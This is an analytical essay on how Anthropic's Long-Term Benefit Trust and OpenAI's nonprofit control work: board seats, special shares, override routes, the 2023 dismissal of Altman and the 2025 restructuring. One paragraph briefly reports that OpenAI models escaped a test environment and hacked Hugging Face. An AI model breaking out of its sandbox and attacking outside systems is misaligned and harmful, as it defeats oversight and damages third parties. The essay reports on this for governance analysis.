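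In 2021 Anthropic needed $124 million, a very small sum by the standards of AI labs. It asked investors to concede some control, which commercial investors have since done repeatedly, and it did not ask them to limit their profits. It therefore seems more likely than not that Anthropic could have found a commercial investor who would accept the planned trust, perhaps at a lower price or after a longer search. Tallinn's money may have saved the founders that trouble. The only term that commercial investors are known to have pushed to remove was OpenAI's profit cap, and no safety-motivated funder is on record as having asked for that cap.

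## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works and who can override it

Commercial investors may have found Anthropic's trust easy to accept because its powers are narrow. The trustees choose most of the directors, who can stop a product release, approve a budget or dismiss the chief executive, but the trustees cannot do these things themselves. The trust therefore restrains the company only if the trustees choose directors who will use these powers, and if nobody else can undo the choice.

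### The 2023 design

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. After that, the trustees were to elect their successors to one-year terms. No trustee could have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic gave the trust the same purpose as the company, so the trustees can't disregard profit. They must use their powers to make the company strike the balance that the law requires of a public benefit corporation.

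The trustees' main power came from the Class T stock, which at first let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors. Morley and colleagues explain that this number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Even if the company missed the milestones, the trustees would elect a majority within four years, by May 2027. They could remove the directors they had elected but could not tell them how to vote, so a trustee who disagreed with a director could only argue or look for a replacement.

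The Class T stock also entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), draws on the charter in force that October and gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to lobby the board or change who sits on it, but no power to veto the action. An ordinary release might not trigger the notice, because a company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the model itself. The trustees would then have to hear about the release from directors or managers.

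### Stein-Perlman's doubts

In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman made the main early criticism of the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objecting that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic and its lawyers had both disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but neither had said how large. The lawyers described this arrangement as a failsafe that protected stockholders against the trustees.

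The missing number mattered because it determined how many votes the trust's supporters would need to protect it. They would need just over a third if two-thirds of the votes were enough to override the trust, but only a little over 15% if the threshold were 85%. A few large investors who wanted a product on the market might gather two-thirds of the votes, but they would struggle to gather 85%.

He was also unsure what the lawyers meant when they wrote that groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust. This power looks less threatening than the power to amend the trust, because stockholders who sued the trustees would have to persuade a judge, whereas an amendment would need only enough stockholder votes.

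He also complained that the trust was slow to fill its seats on the board. The committee that preceded the trust was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, the co-founder of a data company, did not join until 2024. The trustees later added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave them four of the seven directors about a year before the deadline.

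The trust seems to have held this majority of the sitting directors for only a few weeks before Anthropic filed for its listing. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and in early October loops found his seat still empty. The vacancy left the board with three of the trust's directors and three others. The charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees let Dario Amodei settle any vote on which their directors disagreed with the rest of the board.

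Earlier versions of the charter also limited the trust. Certain matters, listed in a confidential agreement, needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred stockholders. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not have decided these matters alone. The charter that loops read no longer contained this rule.

Later documents answered some of Stein-Perlman's questions. He obtained an older charter, which contained the 85% threshold. But for more than three years, outsiders could not read the trust's central document, the trust agreement, which sets the trustees' own rules. On 7 October loops called on Anthropic to publish it, along with a voting agreement that might bind the trust in its choice of directors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic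 filed the trust agreement with its prospectus nineteen days later, together with the agreement that governs the founders' special share.

### Three special shares

The trust kept four of the seven board seats after the listing in November 2026, but the listing changed who elects the other three directors. Before the listing, ordinary stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. Now the founders' share decides all three elections, so the investors no longer have a seat of their own.

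| Share | Holder | What it decides | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | The trust | Four of the seven directors | No expiry date |
| Class F | A holding company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of the other three directors | Fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain specified protections | An employee who joins a rival loses it |

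Class T and Class F each consist of a single share, and Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% by issuing more stock. The percentages cannot be added together across classes, because the trust does not take part in general votes and the founders do not vote on the trust's directors.

Most of the founders have to agree on how to use their joint share of the votes. If they can't, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes, Lichtenberg reported. With all seven founders in the holding company, four have to agree, and that number falls as founders leave. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the test as a majority of the continuing founders, so if only three were left, two of them, possibly the Amodei siblings, could cast 50.1% of the votes.

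The founders will keep this power however much of their stock they give away. They each hold about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own about a tenth of the company, an estimate based on another holding of 846.8 million shares that made up about 5%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes. They may also keep influence over some of the donated shares, since Rijo found that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their stock.

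Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and reported that it could stop company decisions. Yet the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out. Trustees can choose directors who vote on a release but can't vote on it themselves, so the two descriptions are compatible only if those directors carry out the trustees' wishes.

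Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts. This seems right in ordinary times, though their share is only part of the reason. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, so they decide what the directors hear about and when. The trust's directors' majority would matter only if they disagreed with management.

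Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the charter normally needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders. The founders can pass or defeat a proposal in the stockholder vote, and the trust's four directors can block it on the board. Each side can therefore keep the other from selling the company or giving up its status as a public benefit corporation.

### When employees vote

The trust's main power is choosing directors, but its choices are not always final. A committee of the board can send some of them to a vote by employees who hold shares.

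The committee that makes the referral can decide which choices employees get to judge, so its membership matters. At most large companies, a nominating committee of independent directors screens candidates for the board. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors handle nominations, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder or group. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and executive, on its nominating and governance committee. A structure meant to make the board more independent therefore also allows an executive to sit on the committee. If that committee makes the referral, a founder will help decide when employees get to judge the trust's candidates.

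Consulting employees seems reasonable. They know the company far better than ordinary stockholders do, and many joined because they cared about safety. They can also object to a candidate whom the trustees picked for fame or connections.

But employees have interests of their own. Although Class E stock has no financial value, many employees also own ordinary stock, which may lose value if the company delays a product. They also work for managers whose plans the trust's candidate might oppose. Anyone who joins a rival loses their Class E stock. Anthropic presumably included this rule to keep competitors' staff from voting on its board, but it also removes some of the people most likely to have quarrelled with the company.

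### Slowing a release

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model and the trustees think it needs three more months of testing. Three of their four directors agree. The fourth sides with the three directors the founders elected, so the board votes four to three to release it. The trustees decide to replace the fourth director.

To remove a director, the trustees first have to agree among themselves. In October 2026 only four of the five trustee positions were filled, so the trustees could have split two against two, and the director would presumably have stayed. If the trustees do agree, neither the founders nor public stockholders can block the removal in an ordinary vote, because only the Class T share carries a vote on it.

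To delay the release, the trustees would have to seat a replacement as well as remove the director. Removal alone would leave three board members on each side, and under the charter that loops described, the chief executive could break the tie. If that rule still applies, Amodei could go ahead with the release unless he had a conflict of interest. With the replacement seated, the vote would be four to three for waiting.

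The board committee might then send the replacement to an employee vote. If the employees reject the candidate, the tie remains and the trustees have to find somebody else. Staff who wanted the release could stop the trust this way without voting on the release. If the trustees expected such a vote, they might choose a less controversial candidate, who might also be less willing to delay the release.

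Once the new director is in place, the four directors can order a delay. If Amodei refuses, they can dismiss him. They might not want to go that far, because when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, most of the company's staff sided with him within days. The new director could also look at the evidence and decide that the trustees were wrong.

Stockholders who lost money could sue over the delay. They would need $2 million of stock to bring a claim, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83, so thousands of investors could probably do it. They would be unlikely to win if the directors had informed themselves and had no personal stake in the delay. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) reports that stockholders lost the July 2026 Delaware case because of this protection, though the judge left open whether courts might look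 more closely at a sale of control. A product delay is a much more ordinary business decision, so the directors should be at least as safe.

Stockholders might also try to enforce the trust against the trustees. They would have to argue that the trustees had failed to balance the company's interests responsibly, for example by paying no attention to the financial cost. Trustees who had asked for an estimate of that cost and weighed it against the danger would have a good defense.

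The founders could still try to overrule the trust with the employees' help, and they would have a strong financial reason to try. If a delay pushed the share price a tenth below the offer price, each founder's original holding would lose about $2 billion on paper. But a founder who has promised to give most of that holding away may care less about the loss than an ordinary executive would. Some of the founders might also share the trustees' worries.

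Anthropic could release the model while the trustees were still interviewing candidates. The trust left Kreps's seat empty for at least four months, longer than the delay in this example. The trustees would do better to already have directors who would take their worries seriously. Failing that, they could privately tell the fourth director that they were considering a replacement. This might change the vote without any of the later steps, and outsiders would probably never hear of it.

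### After the founders leave

Five of the seven founders have to leave the holding company before their share lapses, which may take decades.

The same dispute would then go differently, because Class A stockholders would elect the other three directors, who might be less loyal to management. The chief executive might be someone the trust's own directors had chosen. The founders could no longer use their share to join the employees against the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic at that stage, since no other single holder would have comparable power.

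Public stockholders would gain the most new influence. Class A stock can carry at most 49.9% of the general votes while the founders' share exists, and will carry all of them afterwards. Large funds that wanted a faster release could elect three sympathetic directors. Those directors would be one vote short of a majority, so the trustees could lose control of the board only by appointing someone who disagreed with them or by leaving a seat vacant. A vacancy gave Amodei a deciding vote in 2026, and a similar one could then give that vote to an executive whom public stockholders preferred.

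Anthropic has also arranged for the board to change more slowly once the founders are gone. KSL reported that the directors will then divide into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. If each group contained one of the stockholders' three seats, a hostile investor would have to win at three annual meetings in a row to fill them all. Most large American companies have moved away from this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to stockholders. Anthropic wants that effect because it worries about who might try to take control of powerful AI.

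The slower timetable may also help the trust because the trust can remove directors as well as elect them. If it keeps that power, the trustees can replace a director mid-term, while public stockholders wait for the next election. But trustees serve for a year at a time, so a director with a long term could spend most of it answering to people who had no part in the appointment.

The prospectus also covers the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, according to KSL. This is a much weaker safeguard, because the new holder could choose most of the directors and the law gives directors wide freedom to decide what the public purpose requires.

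### Changing or ending the trust

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes, either with the board or with the other stockholders. The supermajority rule was for cases when the trustees refused. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats, because the company expected to have less need to correct the design and more reason to protect it.

By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the two overrides that Stein-Perlman had found, the 85% vote and the separate votes of founders and investors, and loops could not find any others. The charter did allow Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes.

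That consent does not make the trust safe, because the trust's powers depend on two documents. The charter gives the Class T share its power to elect directors, while the trust agreement governs the people who use the share and the purposes they may use it for. Someone who can rewrite the trust agreement can put different people in charge of the share without changing the charter. This is why loops thought any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was then still private.

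Under the rule that came with the listing, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, as Mowshowitz reads it. The employees vote as a separate class, and neither group can overrule the trust without the other. Outside stockholders can't overrule it against the founders' wishes because they have less than half of the general votes. If the founders are divided, the outcome may depend on the public, because the founders' share of the votes then follows the Class A vote.

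This makes the trust a better defence against investors than against the people who run Anthropic. If a group of funds wanted to weaken it for profit, the founders could refuse. If the founders wanted to weaken it, the employees would be the main obstacle. They might well resist losing a safeguard that had attracted them to the company, but they might also side with the founders, whom they know and work with, against trustees whom most of them have never met.

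The Series A investors' separate vote was the best candidate for a lasting control right bought by safety-motivated funders, but it seems to have disappeared by the time of the listing. Preferred stock normally converts into ordinary stock when a company goes public, and the structure described in Anthropic's prospectus gives the earliest investors no separate vote. If they still hold their shares, they now vote with the other Class A shareholders.

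An investor might think this exchange is fair. The investors' old vote protected the trust only if they wanted to protect it, and they could have sold their shares to people who didn't. Employees are harder for a hostile buyer to replace. But no funder is known to have asked for the employees' role, so it is hard to count that role among the terms that safety-motivated funders bought.

### From safety specialists to public figures

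The first trustees came largely from AI safety, policy research and effective altruism. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Jason Matheny led RAND, a policy research institute that has long worked on national security. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, which delivers cheap health programmes in poor countries. Neil "Buddy" Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been a managing director of GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities.

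Of the earlier trustees, only Shah, who chairs the trust, remained in October 2026. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. He joined the trust that month, shortly before Anthropic's listing. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's governance.

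In January 2026 the trust named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as a trustee (Anthropic, 2026). By late October he was no longer on the list of trustees, and one seat was empty.

None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI alignment. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The directors it has chosen also fit this description. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have long experience of running or overseeing large organisations, but none is known for research on dangerous AI.

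Anthropic has argued for trustees from a range of fields. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, it said that transformative AI would affect global health, international security and democratic institutions as well as business and technology. In the announcement of Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate how advanced AI would affect workers and economies. In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its managers and investors.

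The disagreement is partly about what kind of mistake the trust should prevent. Sometimes the danger may be hard to see, as when a model behaves well in tests but would behave differently after release. A trustee without technical training would then depend on others to explain the evidence, and many of those best able to do so work for Anthropic. At other times the danger may be obvious, and the hard part is accepting a delay while competitors move ahead. Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, has more experience of such decisions than almost any alignment researcher.

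Narasimhan's appointment shows how the two kinds of experience can overlap. Anthropic noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries. Drug companies routinely hold back potentially lucrative products until they have tested them. He and Liddell, both chosen by the trust, also make up the board's safety and risk committee. They would still need good technical advice, since a chief executive who understands drug trials may not know how to test a model for deception.

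Specialists who can stay are also hard to find. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at a US government institute. People who know the risks well often advise governments, work for rival labs or run groups that assess the labs' models, and any of these jobs can conflict with overseeing Anthropic. A retired central banker has fewer such conflicts. But the trust could have kept one seat for an independent researcher, and in October it had an empty seat.

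Anthropic has said since 2023 that the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company, which gives some reason for caution. Managers may find it easier to suggest respected public figures than people who have criticised them. But the consultation may only help the trustees find good candidates and check for conflicts of interest, and the company has no announced veto.

### What the trustees are known to have done

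The trustees' most visible action has been appointing directors. They also advise the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks, and Anthropic's safety policy gives them a consultative role. Their advice could matter more than a formal vote, especially if managers ask for it early, but Anthropic has published little that would let outsiders tell whether the advice has changed any decisions.

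Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trustees, at most two pages long, before the appendix. The rest of the report is the company's own assessment of its progress in areas such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing the benefits of AI. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, which gives the trustees a regular opportunity to say where they disagree. Because the company publishes the report, a critical commentary would be stronger evidence of the trustees' independence than a favourable one.

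There is no public sign that the trustees have ever removed a director or tried to replace one over a release. Kreps, the only director they appointed who is known to have left, announced that he had stepped down.

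## How OpenAI's nonprofit control held up, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit board lost a public fight with the company's managers in November 2023. It dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November, and four days later he was set to return, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (2026). Anthropic's trustees have never had a public fight with that company's managers.

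### The dismissal and the return

Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two members were Altman and Brockman, who lost his post as chair in the same decision and resigned from the company that day. The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it offered no examples.

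The directors had the right to dismiss Altman because the nonprofit controlled the company and had no shareholders who could overrule its board. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no vote, and it learned of the dismissal only just before the public did. If one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had sided with him, the board would have split three to three. Four votes would not have been enough at the start of the year, when the board had nine members, but three had since left.

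The board named Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, as interim chief executive. When she sided with Altman, it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. On 20 November Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. Most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned (The Markup, 2025). More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

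Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation that spring. Employees could expect to sell at that price only if the company stayed together. No one can tell how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because their colleagues were signing.

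Late on 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman would return as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024, and he had to accept an outside investigation.

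### Why the legal power was not enough

A board that replaces a chief executive can't make anyone work for the successor. This matters more at an AI lab than at, say, a mining company, because so much of the lab's value depends on employees who can leave.

In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new for-profit company it was supposed to control, according to the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* in Musk's lawsuit, published by FindLaw. The nonprofit's board could still give the company orders, but Microsoft had its own contracts with the company that made it the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's cloud computing and gave it rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology. Microsoft widened those rights in 2021 and again in 2023.

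OpenAI's staff could have moved together to Microsoft, which already ran their computers and had a licence to much of their work, so they would not have had to scatter among rivals and start again, as staff leaving an ordinary company do. OpenAI could not have held them to agreements not to join a competitor, because California, where most of them worked, refuses to enforce most such agreements. Microsoft's executives had seen how dependent OpenAI was becoming. Notes from an October 2020 meeting, quoted in the ruling, record their unease that "we are effectively owning" something, which the judge took to be OpenAI.

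The letter also made it safe for each employee to threaten to leave. Someone who threatens to resign alone may lose a good job and change nothing. Once nine-tenths of the staff have signed, the company can't punish them, and anyone who stays may be left with shares in a company that has lost most of its staff.

The directors could have refused to give in. In their letter, staff accused them of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A charity could reasonably take that view, since closing a dangerous lab might well serve humanity. But the same researchers would have continued the same work inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. Even a director who was sure that Altman deserved to be dismissed might therefore have concluded that taking him back was the best option left for the mission.

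The OpenAI board's power had been shrinking for years before the board used it. Each contract with Microsoft made it easier for staff to leave, but none changed the board's right to dismiss the chief executive. A safety-motivated funder who checked only the charter would have missed this loss of power.

### A weak power, or a badly used one

Toner and McCauley took the episode as evidence against self-governance. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that a company's own rules cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments must step in. Toner gave more of the board's reasons on a podcast that month, saying that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

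The other reading is that the board had enough power but used it badly. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, a popular chief executive, without preparing the staff, the main investor or the person they named to replace him. After Altman returned, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but in haste, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

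Sutskever's testimony partly supports each reading. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. But he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. At the 2026 trial, several witnesses called Altman dishonest (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman admitted to misunderstandings and a loss of trust but testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Deseret News, 2026).

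Toner said the directors kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had learned of it. That is a good reason to say nothing before the vote, but it doesn't explain why the directors said so little in the four days afterwards, when staff were choosing sides and had heard only one vague sentence against a chief executive most of them liked.

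A better-prepared board might therefore have kept more of the staff. But preparation would not have changed Microsoft's contracts or the share sale, and part-time directors rarely handle a crisis well. Funders should not pay much for a power that works only when its holders make no mistakes. The finding that the board didn't fire the chief executive over safety also needs some care, because a board that can't trust what he tells it about safety tests has a safety problem, even if its complaint is about honesty.

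The episode is weaker evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a specific danger, because the directors never told staff that Altman was about to release something harmful. If they had shown staff evidence of that, employees who had joined OpenAI because they worried about AI might have backed the board. With a share sale weeks away, they might also still have backed Altman.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

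OpenAI's plans to restructure predated Altman's removal and return in 2023, though Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* says those events "kicked off" the effort. In February 2022, Altman sent Microsoft plans to address the difficulty of having a nonprofit in charge of an increasingly commercial company. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. The stated purpose was to reduce "private benefit risk", the danger that a charity ends up serving private interests, which can lead to the loss of its tax exemption. The events of 2023 probably made the change more urgent, and they gave investors a reason to want it too.

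In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have left the nonprofit with shares and charitable work but no control. Meta, a competitor, urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the conversion, arguing that startups would otherwise enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they were ready to make money. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also petitioned him to act. In April 2025 a group including former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several law professors published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control.

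OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep its nonprofit in control after both attorneys general urged it to, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* (2025), a copy of Delaware's press release. OpenAI did not concede any legal points. Ten days later, its lawyers wrote to Bonta that many of the coalition's arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI (2025)).

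Two state officials stopped a change that the old board probably could not have stopped. Unlike the directors in 2023, they had authority that OpenAI could not escape, because its charity was a Delaware corporation with assets in California and both offices could go to court to protect those assets. Investors had made billions of dollars conditional on the restructuring, so a long court case would have been very expensive for OpenAI even if it had won. It is harder to say how much the petitions and open letters added. They gave the officials legal arguments and made it politically safer for them to act, but the officials' reviews had begun earlier.

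### What the attorneys general obtained

California Attorney General Bonta set out his conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day, with largely the same conditions (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
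|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit gives it up | A company board that the nonprofit appoints |
| Duty of those in charge | Mission ahead of profit | A balance of profit, mission and other interests | The same balance, but only the mission counts on safety and security |
| Who can halt a release | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company's board or the nonprofit's safety committee |
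| Nonprofit's financial claim | What remained after capped returns | Shares | About 26% of the shares |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through its Class N stock. The stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

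These rights are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep its Class N control even if it sold all its ordinary shares. This protects its power from dilution and from its need to raise cash for grants. Bracy's coalition worries, on behalf of potential investors, that a Foundation with no ordinary shares could still control a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

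Under the strictest condition, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary PBC, including Anthropic's, have to balance the two. On paper, OpenAI's directors therefore have a firmer duty to the mission than Anthropic's when a dangerous model would make a lot of money.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in 2024, can order the company to reduce a risk. It can also halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI had to give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's safety decisions. It also had to supply the Foundation with free staff and technology. If OpenAI and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

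Some of these protections have gaps. The company's charter doesn't define "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need that approval. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N stock. The Foundation would have to notify California 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or a material cut in its Class N rights. The attorney general could then hire experts at the Foundation's expense and prepare a lawsuit, but the memorandum gives California no veto.

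The settlement also narrowed the nonprofit's power to put the mission first. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with investors put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, but that rule now covers only safety and security. Decisions to put advertising in a chatbot, or to raise its price for poor countries, would presumably be made by balancing the mission against profit.

Even so, the nonprofit kept its right to choose directors when the company's own managers tried to take that right away while investors were pressing for change. Few other terms in this history have passed such a hard test. But funders can take little credit for this. The attorneys general did the bargaining, and they could do it because the founders had set OpenAI up as a charity ten years earlier.

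### One set of directors, two boards

The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is odd because the two boards have mostly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee. The attorneys general required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and see its papers.

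If the company's board approved a sale of assets that would harm the mission, the sale would still need the Foundation's consent. The same directors would then meet as the Foundation's board and judge their own decision. They have a different legal duty in that role, and California requires annual training to remind them of it. The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating company also signed the memorandum with California on the Foundation's behalf.

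Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offered stronger protection than the earlier proposals, but that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

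The settlement required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both the Foundation's board and the company's. Both run companies that are notable OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a September report by the campaign behind the 2025 open letter. Later in July, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

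Christiano, who once advised Open Philanthropy and served as a trustee of Anthropic's trust, is probably the OpenAI director best known for work on alignment. No funder is known to have asked for his appointment, which came six years after Open Philanthropy's grant ended. His appointment meets Delaware's version of the requirement. California's version refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but Bonta's office is unlikely to object to an extra outsider.

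The best evidence that the Foundation uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the 2026 trial. He said that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. That is more than outsiders know about any intervention by Anthropic's trustees. But Kolter did not explain what the committee had found or how long the delays lasted. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked for little.

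Not For Private Gain was less favourable on other points. By September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public sign that it had staff to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to give money away. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant that the Foundation had no safety role, but the Foundation has the power to halt releases, so this was a strange answer from its chair.

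In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The campaigners could not establish whether anybody had told the safety committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The power to halt a release is of little use against this kind of accident, which happened before any release. The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models, but part-time directors can't follow that work day to day without their own staff.

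OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027 or sooner. The campaigners want it to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the sale. Bracy's coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain the risks of this structure to buyers. Bracy says California's attorney general told the coalition that an investigation of OpenAI was still under way.

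### Musk's attempt to enforce his gifts

Elon Musk also tried to hold OpenAI to its origins by suing as a donor in *Musk v. Altman*, filed in August 2024. His $38 million in gifts included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. He had no shares, and OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him.

Musk argued that his gifts had created a *charitable trust*, which in California requires a donor who intends to create a trust, some property and a charitable purpose. If the gifts qualified, OpenAI had to use them for that purpose, even if its directors later decided otherwise. Musk said the purpose came with two fundamental terms: OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had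 given the money without conditions (The Decoder, 2026).

In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to order an immediate halt to the restructuring, but indicated that she would be inclined to block it if the gifts had created a trust (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 she sent the case to trial.

OpenAI had argued that Musk had no right to sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "special interest", such as a charity's own trustees. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for allegedly failing to appoint someone qualified to a professorship the donor had funded. Gonzalez Rogers relied on both cases to let Musk sue. He kept that right even though he had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts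 whose managers legally own whatever the donor pays in.

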